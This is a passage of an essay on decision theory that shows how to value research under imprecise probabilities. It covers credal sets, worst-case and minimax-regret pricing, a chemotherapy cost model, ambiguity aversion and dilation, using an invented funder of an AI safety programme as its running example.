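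4. Under P, no option has an expected regret below the value of perfect information under P, and the same holds for Q. So the value under the mixture is at least w times the value under P plus 1 − w times the value under Q.

In the running example, p = 0.5 is a mixture of 0.4 and 0.7 with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Mixing the values of information at 0.4 and 0.7 in the same proportions gives 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 30, or about 36.7, but the value at 0.5 is 50. It is higher because a funder at 0.5 has an expected regret of 50 whichever option it picks, while funders at 0.4 and 0.7 can each pick the option with less expected regret at their own probability.

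So the value of perfect information under a mixture is never below the lowest value among the functions that went into it. The lowest value in the set must therefore occur at an extreme member, meaning one that isn't a mixture of other members. If the set consists of a dozen probability functions and all their mixtures, the analyst only needs to calculate the value for those dozen and take the smallest.

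The highest value may lie inside the set, but an analyst can still find it exactly by choosing weights for the extreme members that make the lowest expected regret among the options as high as possible. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Here the analyst puts weight w on p = 0.4 and the rest on p = 0.7. The expected regret is 30 + 30w for funding and 70 − 30w for holding back. The smaller of the two is greatest when they are equal, at w = 2/3, where both are 50.

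If the funder can choose at random, the top of the range for the value of perfect information is also the lowest worst-case expected regret the funder can guarantee. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define a generalised entropy, which is the lowest expected loss available under a given probability function. They prove that, under broad conditions, its maximum over a convex set of probability functions (one that contains all mixtures of its members) equals the smallest worst-case expected loss that any choice, including a random one, can guarantee. If we read loss as regret, the generalised entropy is the value of perfect information. A funder who tosses a fair coin between funding and holding back has an expected regret of 0.5 × 100(1 − p) + 0.5 × 100p = 50 at every p in the range, and no other way of choosing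 has a lower maximum. Without the coin, funding the programme has the lowest maximum expected regret, which is 60.

### Partial and sample information

The value of perfect information is concave in p because the best plan for using the information doesn't depend on p. Whatever its credence, the funder should fund the programme if it learns that the programme helps and hold back if it learns the opposite. The value of deciding with perfect information is therefore a single straight line, 100p.

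With a study, the best plan can depend on p. An unfavourable finding from the 80% study lowers a credence of 0.6 to about 0.27, so the funder should hold back. The same finding lowers a credence of 0.9 only to about 0.69, so the funder should still go ahead. Each plan's expected value is a straight line in p, and the value of deciding with the study is the highest of these lines at each p. The highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning it bends upwards. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the same reason why a decision-maker's highest expected payoff is convex in their beliefs.

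The value of deciding without the study is also the highest of several lines, so it is convex too. The study's value is one convex function minus another, and Iskandar points out that such a difference may be neither convex nor concave. The 80% study is worth 0 at p = 0.1, 0 at p = 0.2 and 10 at p = 0.3. If its value were concave, it would be at least 5 at p = 0.2, the average of its values at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3.

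In this example the lowest value is still at one end of any range, because the study's value rises and then falls as p increases. A third option can change that. Suppose the funder can support the programme, support a campaign against it, or make a routine grant. The campaign is worth 100 if the programme would backfire and −100 if it would help, and the grant is worth 40 either way. The grant is best for p between 0.3 and 0.7. At p = 0.5 the 60% study is worth nothing, because its result moves the probability only to 0.4 or 0.6, where the grant is still best. At p = 0.7 the funder would switch from the grant to the programme after a favourable finding, so the study is worth 8.4, and by symmetry it is worth the same at p = 0.3. For the range 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest value is therefore in the middle, and an analyst who looked only at the ends would wrongly conclude that the study is worth at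 least 8.4. Perfect information is worth 60 throughout this range.

Partial information, which means learning one uncertain quantity exactly while others stay unknown, has the same problem. In Iskandar's example, the decision-maker can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take an action whose payoff depends on two uncertain quantities. They can learn only the first, which takes each of two values with probability 1/2. If it takes the first value, the action pays 1 or −2, depending on the other quantity. If it takes the second value, the action pays 3 or −1. Let t be the probability of the worse payoff in each case. The decision-maker should always act at t = 0 and never act at t = 1, so the information is worthless at both extremes. At t = 4/7, acting without the information has an expected value of exactly 0. With the information, the decision-maker can act only in the case with the better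 payoffs, which raises the expected value to 5/14, or about 0.36.

Iskandar shows that if a single option is best without the information throughout the set, the value of a study is convex, so its highest value occurs at an extreme member. The three-option example satisfies this condition between 0.3 and 0.7, so the study's value peaks at the ends. The lowest value may still occur inside the set. In general, an analyst who wants the full range has to calculate the study's value for many mixtures as well as for the extreme members, and checking too few mixtures can make the range look narrower than it is.

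### A chemotherapy model

Iskandar applies these results to a model of chemotherapy side effects that health economists often use to test value-of-information methods. The decision is whether to give standard care or a treatment that has a higher drug cost but makes side effects less likely to put patients in hospital. The model follows patients through four states (ambulatory care, hospital care, recovery and death), values each year of life in full health at £20,000, and subtracts costs.

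This model has several defensible sources of evidence, which give different estimates. Iskandar uses three estimates of the treatment's effect, one from trial data alone, one from pooled studies and one that deliberately gives the evidence of benefit less weight. Iskandar also uses two sources for patients' initial risk of going into hospital and two for the risk of dying there. Combining these in every way gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 probability functions, which Iskandar calls generating measures. The credal set contains these 12 and all their mixtures.

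A conventional analysis would pick one of the 12. Iskandar's reference analysis uses the pooled estimate of the treatment's effect, and under it the new treatment is better by about £150 per patient and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. The picture across the set is quite different:

| Probability function | Better option | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|---|
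| Lowest in the set (effect from trial data alone) | New treatment | £84 |
| Reference analysis | New treatment | £329 |
| Highest of the 12 generating measures | Standard care, narrowly | £349 |
| Highest in the set, including mixtures | Tie | £514 |

The reference value is £245 above the bottom of the range and £185 below the top. Iskandar suggests reporting both differences, because they show how much the reference analysis might overstate or understate the value if other defensible assumptions hold.

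As with p = 0.5 in the running example, perfect information is worth most where the two options tie. The mixture that produces £514 gives a weight of 0.37 to a function under which the new treatment is better and 0.63 to one under which standard care is better. The recommended treatment therefore changes within the set. It is the new treatment on the estimates from trial data alone and standard care on the conservative ones. Two of the 12 measures give almost identical values, about £348 and £349, but lead to opposite recommendations.

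The range includes £514 only if the credal set includes mixtures of the 12 measures. If the analyst treats the measures as separate scenarios, the range is £84 to £349. An AI funder with two defensible analyses, one giving p = 0.4 and the other p = 0.7, would face the same issue. Perfect information is worth 40 under the first analysis and 30 under the second, but if every mixture is included, the range is 30 to 50.

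Someone who thinks one of the two analyses is right, but can't say which, has a reason to include the mixtures, because any weighting of the two gives a probability in between, while someone who regards a weighted average as a third opinion that nobody has defended has a reason to leave them out. Iskandar includes them, which puts the top of the range at £514, but also reports the top without them, £349. That seems sensible, because readers who saw only £514 couldn't tell that none of the 12 analyses gives a value that high. The bottom of the range is £84 either way, because the lowest value always occurs at one of the 12. If an analyst can defend particular weights, Iskandar recommends using them to average the measures and then applying the standard formula.

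Iskandar also estimates the value of a trial that would measure the treatment's effect. Under the reference analysis, that value rises from about £97 per patient with 20 people in each arm to £243 with 150 and £320 with 2,000. For the largest trial, the value ranges from about £78 to £339 across the 12 measures. This range may be too narrow, because the calculation leaves out the mixtures and the shortcut for perfect information doesn't apply to trials.

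These figures illustrate a method and aren't evidence about a real treatment. They come from simulations, with standard errors of about £2 to £4 for the value of perfect information, in a preprint whose author works for the medical device company Medtronic. The results also depend on who constructs the 12 probability measures. Here the analyst could use trials and a patient registry, while a funder of work on AI would have to base many of its measures on arguments.

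### Comparing the range with a threshold

The range of values is most useful when the research's value must exceed a threshold, such as its cost. Iskandar distinguishes three cases. If the whole range is above the threshold, the research is worthwhile under every probability function in the set. If the whole range is below it, the research isn't worthwhile under any of them. If the threshold is within the range or exactly at one end, whether the research is worthwhile depends on which function the analyst uses.

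In the chemotherapy model, perfect information is worth more than £50 per patient under every function and does not exceed £800 under any. Whether it exceeds a threshold of £250 depends on the function. The conventional analysis gives the reference value of £329, so someone who saw only that analysis would think the research was clearly worthwhile at the £250 threshold, although the evidence also allows values as low as £84.

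For the programme with p from 0.4 to 0.7, the 80% study is worth 10 to 30, depending on p. It is worthwhile at every probability in the range if it costs 5, and at none if it costs 35. If it costs 20, it is worthwhile only for p strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so a funder would have to rule out 0.4 itself and all probabilities of 0.6 and above before concluding that the study is worth its cost.

If perfect information is worth less than the threshold under every probability function in the set, so is every possible study of the same question. But a study can fall below the threshold even when perfect information is above it throughout the set. Perfect information about the programme is worth at least 30, well above a cost of 20, but the 60% study is worth at most 10. Similarly, the £50 result doesn't show that any particular chemotherapy trial is worth £50 per patient under every function in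 the set.

### What happens as the range widens

A more cautious funder might let p lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and one in complete ignorance might allow every value from 0 to 1. The ranges of values then become:

| Range for p | Perfect information | 80% study | 60% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 to 50 | 20 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 30 to 50 | 10 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
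| 0 to 1 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 10 |

Once the range for p includes 0.5, widening it can only lower the bottom of any range of values, not raise the top. The bottom is the least the information can be worth at any probability in the range for p. For perfect information, this guaranteed value falls to 10 when p can be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and to zero under complete ignorance, when p can be anything from 0 to 1.

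This happens, even though the people who know least would seem to have the most to learn, because a wider credal set also contains more extreme probabilities. Someone who held one of those would be nearly certain what to do. For example, a funder who allows every probability has to include p = 0.01. At that probability, it would hold back and see only a 1% chance that perfect information would change its mind, so the information would be worth 1.

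Less accurate studies lose their guaranteed value sooner as the range widens. In the running example, a study can have a guaranteed value only if its accuracy exceeds both the highest probability that the programme helps and the highest probability that it backfires. The 80% study therefore has a guaranteed value only if the whole range for p lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the 60% study only if it lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. A funder with a wide range needs a very accurate study to be sure that the research is worth something at every probability in that range.

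Small changes in the range for p have limited effects on the value of perfect information. Iskandar proves that the range of values for perfect information is no wider than the distance between the two furthest members of the credal set, multiplied by the largest spread in any option's regret. That spread is 100 in the running example, so a range for p that is 0.3 wide can't produce a range of values more than 30 wide. For 0.4 to 0.7, the actual width is 20. Moving one end of the range for p by 0.02 changes either end of the range of values by at most 2. Somewhat arbitrary ends for the range for p therefore matter much less here than in the choice between funding and holding back.

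Even under complete ignorance, the funder can reject any study that costs more than 50. It can't conclude that a cheaper or even free study is worthwhile at every probability, because no study is worth anything at p = 0 or p = 1. The funder also may not be able to gain the high values in the table. As with the coin of unknown bias, findings from the 80% study can't narrow a range that contains everything strictly between 0 and 1, yet the study's standard value goes up to 30. That figure is correct for someone whose credence starts at exactly 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2, but the ignorant funder doesn't start with a single credence.

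## How much would a worst-case decision-maker pay for research?

With p from 0.4 to 0.7, the standard value of perfect information about the programme runs from 30 to 50, so a funder needs a decision rule to arrive at one price. Economists often use the worst-case rule (Γ-maximin), which selects the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its modern foundation in 1989 by deriving it from axioms about preferences, under the name maxmin expected utility. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, point out that the statistician Abraham Wald had suggested a similar approach in 1947.

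*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability function in the set that gives you the lowest expected gain. If the set contains every probability function, the rule ranks options by their worst possible outcome.

The calculations below assume that the funder commits to one complete plan before any research, such as "fund after a favourable finding, otherwise hold back", and judges each plan by its lowest expected value. The commitment matters because applying the worst-case rule again after the finding can lead to a different choice.

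### The price in the running example

The price is the best guarantee the funder can get with the research minus the best it can get without. For perfect information, Iskandar writes this as follows, where min over P means the lowest value in the credal set:

Worst-case value of perfect information = min over P of Σₛ P(s) maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ min over P of Σₛ P(s) v(a, s)

These are the steps for p from 0.4 to 0.7, again using the invented figures for the programme:

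1. Funding is worth 200p − 100, which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is −20. Holding back is worth 0 at every p. Without research, the funder therefore holds back and has a guarantee of 0.

2. With perfect information, the funder expects 100p, which is at least 40. It will pay up to 40 − 0 = 40.

3. Following the 80% study yields 100p − 20, which is at least 20, so the funder will pay up to 20 for that study. Following the 60% study yields 100p − 40, which could be as low as 0, so the funder will pay nothing for it.

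Funding and both research plans do worst when p is lowest, so this funder behaves exactly like someone with a precise credence of 0.4. Auster and colleagues note that in any two-option problem where one state is at least as good as the other whichever option you choose, a worst-case chooser behaves exactly like a Bayesian who starts with the most pessimistic probability in the set.

If the range widens to 0.1 to 0.9, perfect information guarantees only 10, so the most the funder would pay for it falls from 40 to 10. Following the 80% study could now be worth −10, so the funder would do better to ignore its finding and would pay nothing for it.

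Widening the range can also raise the price. Suppose a funder with a precise credence of 0.7 would pay 30 for perfect information. If the range becomes 0.6 to 0.8, the price rises to 40, and at 0.5 to 0.9 it reaches 50. At 0.4 to 1 it falls back to 40. While the lower end is above 0.5, the funder would fund the programme without the information. Each 0.01 drop in the lower end then lowers the worst-case value of funding by 2 but that of the informed plan by only 1, so the price rises. Below 0.5, the funder would otherwise hold back, which is safe, so a further drop lowers only the value of the informed plan and the price falls.

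### Two opposed options and no safe one

Now suppose that the funder in the three-option example can't hold back and must support either the programme or the campaign against it. In each state, one of these gains 100 and the other loses 100. With perfect information, the funder chooses the right side in both states and gains 100 whatever p is.

| Expected value | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Lowest |
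|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | −20 | 0 | 40 | −20 |
| Campaign | 20 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Better of the two | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| With perfect information | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without information, the funder chooses the programme, which guarantees −20. It will therefore pay up to 100 − (−20) = 120 for perfect information. The standard value is 80 at p = 0.4, 100 at p = 0.5 and 60 at p = 0.7, so this price is higher than the standard value at every probability in the range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, each option guarantees −80 and the price rises to 180, although the standard value never exceeds 100.

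Iskandar uses a smaller version of the example to prove that this can happen. There are two states and two strategies. One strategy yields 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The credal set contains every probability. Each strategy guarantees only −1 and perfect information guarantees 1, so the price is 2, while the standard value is at most 1.

The excess arises because the funder judges the two options at different probabilities, the programme at p = 0.4 and the campaign at p = 0.7. Each option has a negative expected value at the probability used for it. The standard calculation uses the same p throughout, and at every p the better option is worth at least 0. Suppose perfect information costs 110. The worst-case funder buys it, because a sure −10 is better than a guarantee of −20. Someone with a precise credence anywhere in the range would refuse,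 because they can get at least 0 in expectation without it.

The excess disappears if the funder can choose at random. Tossing a fair coin between the programme and the campaign has an expected value of 0 at every p. This raises the guarantee without information from −20 to 0 and lowers the price to 100, the same as for the wider range. The coin toss has the same expected value as perfect information bought for 100, so the funder has no reason to pay more. Iskandar shows that, in general, when random mixtures are allowed, the worst-case price of perfect information never exceeds the highest standard value. However, the funder must abide by the result of the toss. If the coin selects the campaign, the funder will be tempted to switch, because the campaign alone has a guarantee of −40.

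Iskandar leaves out random mixtures because health services often can't randomise between treatments. A funder can usually decline both proposals or split its money between them, and either would have the same effect as the coin if half the money has half the effect. A price of 120 therefore makes the most sense for a body that has to choose one of two incompatible policies.

The worst-case price of perfect information is at least as high as the lowest standard value in the range. At the probability where deciding with perfect information is worth least, the best uninformed option is worth at least as much as the funder's guarantee, so the standard value there is no higher than the worst-case price.

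In Iskandar's chemotherapy model, the worst-case price is about £189 per patient, compared with a standard value of £329 in the reference analysis and a range of £84 to £514. An analyst can compute the worst-case price from the 12 original measures alone, because a fixed plan always has its lowest expected value at one of them.

### Do precautionary regulators buy more research?

*Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth, 2015) compares two regulators who have no evidence about which of two states is true. One does a conventional cost-benefit analysis with a probability of 1/2. The other applies the worst-case rule to a probability range of 3/8 to 5/8, which is how the paper models the precautionary principle. Each can buy research at low, medium or high precision for 55, 110 or 165 million.

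In one case, modelled on a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous E. coli strain in Europe, the regulator must ban either cucumbers or sprouts. The right ban is worth 500 million euros and the wrong one costs 500 million. In the other case, the regulator can approve a pesticide, for a gain or loss of 500 million dollars, or reject it for 0. The net benefits of research, in millions, are:

| Case and regulator | Low | Medium | High |
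|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, cost-benefit | 261 | 322 | 310 |
| Outbreak, worst-case | 197 | 295 | 299 |
| Pesticide, cost-benefit | 103 | 106 | 73 |
| Pesticide, worst-case | 48 | 46 | 11 |

The cost-benefit regulator chooses medium precision in both cases, while the worst-case regulator chooses high precision for the outbreak and low precision for the pesticide. Heyen and colleagues attribute this difference to two opposing effects. Under "research pessimism", the regulator puts more weight on the state in which information achieves less. Research on the pesticide helps only if the pesticide is harmless, to which the worst-case regulator gives a probability of 3/8. Under "precautionary learning", the regulator still uses the worst of its updated probabilities after a finding, and extra precision improves that worst case quickly. Research pessimism doesn't arise for the outbreak, because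 its two states are symmetrical.

Even for the outbreak, the worst-case regulator values each level of research less than the cost-benefit regulator does. It buys more research because moving from medium to high precision costs another 55 million, and it gains 59 million from that step, while the cost-benefit regulator gains only 43 million.

This result depends on reapplying the worst-case rule after every finding. The regulator uses one end of its range after evidence against sprouts and the other end after evidence against cucumbers. If it planned in advance, it would see that following the research is equally likely to be right whichever vegetable is to blame. Its figures would then match the cost-benefit regulator's, and it would choose medium precision too. The pesticide result doesn't change, because approving the pesticide after a favourable finding has its worst case at 3/8 under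 both approaches. So the model supports the claim that precaution can reduce research more strongly than the claim that precaution can increase it.

Heyen and colleagues conclude that a precautionary mandate will often leave a regulator less informed. They suggest a separate body could decide how much research to do.

### Other rules that give a price

A weighted best-worst rule scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. Suppose the weights are equal and p is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected value of funding then ranges from −20 to 40, so funding scores 10, while holding back scores 0. With perfect information, the expected value ranges from 40 to 70, which scores 55. A decision-maker using this rule would therefore pay up to 55 − 10 = 45 for perfect information.

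The price depends on how much weight the worst case gets, which Iskandar says must be justified by the context of the decision. A funder that considers only the best case pays up to 30. The price rises to 50 when the worst case gets two-thirds of the weight, then falls to 40 when the worst case gets all the weight. Weighting the two cases equally amounts to treating p as 0.55, the midpoint of the range, so Elga's complaint about exact prices based on thin evidence applies here too.

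Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret here means how far an option's expected value falls short of the best option available at the same p. Because it depends on what else is available, we can't value each option separately and subtract. Instead, we add "buy perfect information for c" to the menu and find the highest c at which the funder still chooses it:

1. Funding has its largest regret at p = 0.4, where it is worth −20 and holding back is worth 0. The regret is 20, provided that c is at least 40.

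2. Holding back has its largest regret at p = 0.7. Funding is worth 40 there, so the regret is at least 40.

3. Buying is worth 100p − c. At p = 0.7 this is 70 − c, against 40 for funding, so the regret is c − 30. At p = 0.4 the regret is only c − 40.

4. Buying therefore has the smallest maximum regret as long as c − 30 is at most 20, which means the funder pays up to 50.

How much the funder will pay depends on the benchmark used to measure regret. If we compare each option with the best outcome in the true state, as in the proof about the lowest standard value, funding has a maximum expected regret of 60 and buying the research has a regret of c, so the funder pays up to 60.

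Using the version with the menu, the prices in the running example are:

| | Perfect information, 0.4 to 0.7 | 80% study, 0.4 to 0.7 | Perfect information, 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% study, 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 30 to 50 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 30 |
| Worst-case rule | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 30 | 90 | 70 |

For the narrower range, the prices under the three rules differ by at most 10. For the wider range, the worst-case funder would pay 10 for perfect information and the minimax-regret funder would pay 90. Funding and holding back can each fall short of the other by 80 over that range, and the minimax-regret funder pays a lot to avoid both mistakes. But a price of 90 is hard to defend, because no probability makes the information worth more than 50. Tossing a coin to decide whether to fund has an expected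 value of 100p − 50, the same as buying perfect information for 50, so a funder willing to toss a coin should never pay more than 50.

### Ambiguity aversion and the demand for information

Economists call people ambiguity averse if they dislike not knowing the probabilities, beyond any dislike of risk itself. The worst-case rule is one model of this. Another is the smooth ambiguity model, which calculates expected utility under each candidate probability and penalises the spread between the results. Unlike a credal set, it needs a weight for each candidate probability.

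*Ambiguity and the value of information* (Snow, 2010) uses a version of the smooth model to study information that resolves ambiguity by revealing the correct probabilities. This information is worth more when there is more ambiguity, and when the person dislikes ambiguity more. Neither result holds for the worst-case planner. If research revealed p exactly but not whether the programme would help, the funder with p from 0.4 to 0.7 would pay nothing for it, because p might turn out to be below 0.5 and the funder would then hold back anyway. The funder would still pay nothing if the range widened to 0.1 to 0.9.

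*The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) analyses how much someone would pay to learn the mix of green and blue balls in an urn before betting on the colour of one. In one version, the person has to take the bet whatever they learn. Under standard theory, the information is then worthless because it can't change any choice. The paper uses Choquet expected utility, in which the weights on events needn't add up to one, and finds that an ambiguity-averse person would still pay for the information. If the bet pays 100 or 0, a risk-neutral person with the strongest possible ambiguity aversion would pay up to 50. Risk aversion lowers the price, because the person gives up a certain amount for a bet that is still risky.

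Hoy, Peter and Richter (2014), in *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity*, reach the opposite conclusion about a free genetic test. In their model, ambiguity-averse people never take the test if it can't affect their decisions, which might help explain why so few people take such tests. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) attributes the conflict to different assumptions about what people dislike. In Snow's kind of model, people dislike not knowing the correct probability of disease, while in Hoy and colleagues' model they don't mind that but dislike not knowing what the test will show. Felder and Sevim (2024), in *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*, find the same difference. The ordinary smooth model raises the value of genetic information for people who think they probably don't carry the mutation, while an extension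 in which people dislike uncertain test results lowers it.

The effect also depends on what people would do without the test. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds that when the probability of disease is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion makes testing more attractive to people who would otherwise go untreated and less attractive to people who would otherwise be treated. A patient's prospects depend most on the unknown probability with no treatment, less with testing, and least with treatment without a test. Ambiguity aversion could therefore raise or lower overall demand for testing. The running example has a similar structure. Over the range 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value varies by 60 for funding, 30 for perfect information and 0 for holding back. Caution therefore makes research look better compared with funding but worse compared with holding back.

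In an experiment on health choices, Attema et al. (2018) found that people treated ambiguous and known probabilities alike for gains, but were more pessimistic when the probabilities of losses were ambiguous. Attema et al. infer that ambiguity aversion may affect value-of-information analyses when losses are possible, as with a programme that could backfire.

### Should one extreme probability set the budget?

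Iskandar recommends the worst-case rule for bodies such as health payers and regulators that need conclusions to hold under every probability function compatible with the evidence. In the running example, a funder that pays 40 or less for perfect information does at least as well in expectation as one that holds back, for every p between 0.4 and 0.7. But it can do worse than one that funds immediately. At p = 0.7, funding immediately is worth 40, while buying the information for 40 is worth only 30.

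People disagree about whether public bodies should be ambiguity averse. According to *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks these bodies shouldn't let anxiety about uncertainty influence their decisions. Others reply that caution is sensible when any precise belief would be somewhat arbitrary.

A more specific objection is that a single extreme probability in the credal set can determine the price. Suppose nine advisers put p between 0.4 and 0.7, and the funder would pay up to 40. If a tenth adviser says 0.1 and the funder adds it to the set, the price drops to 10, however good the other nine's reasons are. Troffaes considers the rule appropriate only for someone who wants the most pessimistic solution and is willing to ignore other reasonable ones. Iskandar also accepts that it can be too conservative when the set is broad.

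Defenders can reply that the set need not include every probability the evidence allows. Heyen and colleagues stress that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set is part of the decision-maker's preferences, and its size can be read as a degree of caution. On this view, the tenth adviser affects the budget only if the funder chooses to be cautious enough to include 0.1.

This deals with the stray adviser, but it gives up a lot. Two funders with the same evidence could set prices of 10 and 40 just because their temperaments differ, and neither could present its price as the one the evidence supports. A funder that adopted a range to avoid going beyond the evidence should take the most care over its lower end, because moving that end from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the price of perfect information by 10, while moving the upper end from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change it.

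## Can free evidence leave a decision-maker worse off?

The worst-case prices above assume that the funder commits to one complete plan before any research. Many decision-makers instead read a report and then choose afresh, applying their usual rule to their updated beliefs. A decision-maker who does this with the worst-case rule and probability ranges may expect a free and accurate report to make its decision worse, and may pay to avoid reading it.

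### Two urns

Bradley and Steele use marbles to illustrate the problem. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are split between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to select an urn and then draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or you can decline and get 0.

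Before you learn which urn the coin selected, your credence in black is exactly 0.5. For example, if X holds seven black marbles, then Y holds three, and the average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5. Every other split gives the same average, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

Now suppose you learn, for free, that the coin selected X. That urn could hold any number of black marbles from none to ten, so your credence in black widens to the range from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet now runs from −1 to 3. Learning that the coin selected Y would have the same effect. This is dilation, in which your credence range for some event widens whatever you learn. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman introduced the concept in 1993.

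Before the news, your ignorance about the two urns cancelled out, because fewer black marbles in X meant more in Y. The news removes that cancellation without taking away anything you knew. You are left with the question of how many black marbles X holds, which you could never answer.

Someone who applies the worst-case rule after the news declines the bet, since it could be worth −1. They can foresee that they will decline it whichever urn the coin selects. If they use backward induction, they predict their later choices and then choose now in light of them. By this reasoning, learning leads to 0 and staying ignorant leads to 1, so they would pay up to 1 to stay ignorant.

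### A report about the programme

The funder can face the same problem. Suppose p is exactly 0.6, because 60% of many similar programmes helped. A free report will reveal whether the leading AI developers intend to share the programme's results with one another. Let X be the finding that they do. Developers shared the results of half the earlier programmes, so the funder gives X a probability of 0.5. Nobody recorded which half. Sharing might bring safety methods to careless developers, or it might spread insights that speed up dangerous systems.

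Let a be the probability that the programme helps if the report finds X, and suppose the funder can only say that a lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The probabilities after the two findings must average 0.6, so the probability after not-X is 1.2 − a, which also lies between 0.3 and 0.9. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

Without the report, funding is worth 20. After either finding, funding is worth anything from −40 to 80, so a funder who judges options by their worst case declines to fund and gets 0. Because the funder can foresee this, it would pay up to 20 not to read the report.

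Many studies don't have this effect. With p from 0.4 to 0.7, a favourable finding from the 80% study moves the range to between about 0.73 and 0.90, and an unfavourable one to between about 0.14 and 0.37. The worst-case funder then funds after good news and holds back after bad news, as it would have planned to do. In the sharing example, the problem is not knowing whether a finding is good or bad news. Some evidence about AI is ambiguous in the same way. News that a second laboratory has caught up with the leader could make a safety programme more urgent, or mean that it comes too late to matter.

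### Why the committee avoids what each member wants

If we again think of the credal set as a committee, Good's theorem applies to each member. Bradley and Steele describe two extreme members: Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White, who is sure that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black were in charge, she would bet after hearing "X" and decline after hearing "Y", so she expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from learning and only 1 from staying ignorant. Mr White would do the reverse and also expects 1.5. So it seems the committee should unanimously choose to learn.

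The argument fails because the two members agreed only that learning would be good if each could make the later choice alone, and neither will. After "X", the committee will listen to Mr White, who thinks the bet is sure to lose, and after "Y" it will listen to Mrs Black, so it will decline the bet either way. Knowing this, both members value learning at 0 and vote to stay ignorant.

The funder's committee is in the same position:

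| Value according to the member with | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Report, this member decides | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Report, worst-case rule decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Members whose *a* is between 0.5 and 0.7 would gain nothing from the report, because funding would still be among their best options after either finding. The others would pay for it if they could decide alone. None of them would pay to avoid the report unless they expected the group to decide by the worst-case rule.

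### What changes if the funder plans in advance

A theorem of Iskandar's seems to contradict all this. Under the worst-case rule, free information never has negative value, provided that the available plans include those that ignore the finding. One such plan is to choose the option that had the best guarantee before the research, whatever the research finds. This plan has the same guarantee as that option, so the best available plan has a guarantee at least as high.

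With the sharing report, the funder has four plans:

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund after either finding | 20 | 20 |
| Hold back after either finding | 0 | 0 |
| Fund only after X | 100a − 50 | −20 |
| Fund only after not-X | 70 − 100a | −20 |

The best plan is to fund after either finding, which guarantees 20, the same as funding without the report. So the report is worth 0, and the funder has no reason to pay to avoid it.

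Both results are correct, because they evaluate the choice at different times. Iskandar judges each complete plan once, before the report arrives. At that point, if a is 0.3, funding is worth −40 after X but 80 after not-X, which averages 20. In backward induction, the funder is expected to apply the rule again after reading the report. If the report finds X, the 80 can no longer offset the −40.

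Iskandar also shows that information can have a negative value if the decision-maker isn't allowed to ignore it. In the example, an action yields 1 if an observed signal matches a hidden state and −1 if it doesn't, while doing nothing yields 0. One probability function in the set makes a match certain and another makes a mismatch certain. Someone who must act on one signal and do nothing on the other can guarantee only −1/2, compared with 0 for someone who may do nothing in both cases. If the funder likewise had to choose between the last two plans in the table, its guarantee would fall from 20 to −20.

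Iskandar thinks this problem won't arise when setting research priorities, because an analyst is always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. But the worst-case chooser in the urn example has this freedom too. After reading the report, the funder can still fund the programme, and it holds back only because its rule now favours holding back. "Not acting" also misdescribes the plan that protects the funder, which requires spending the money. Iskandar's theorem therefore helps only a funder that will carry out its earlier plan even when applying the worst-case rule again would favour a different choice.

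### Should the funder keep to its plan?

In philosophers' terms, a resolute decision-maker follows the plan that looked best at the outset, and a sophisticated one reasons by backward induction. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that free evidence is always worth having for people who are certain they will be resolute. This holds for many theories of rational choice, including many designed for imprecise credences.

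The argument is that better evidence makes more plans available, which does no harm to a decision-maker who will carry out the best of them. Suppose the funder can choose between the 80% study and one that is right 90% of the time. With the 90% study, it can reproduce any plan the 80% study allows by acting on the finding with probability 7/8 and on the opposite finding with probability 1/8. The finding it acts on is then right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. It can also act on the 90% study's actual finding every time, which no plan based on the 80% study can match.

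The one assumption Ye needs about the decision rule is that adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible. Minimax regret doesn't satisfy this assumption, but the worst-case rule does, because a plan's worst case doesn't depend on which other options are available.

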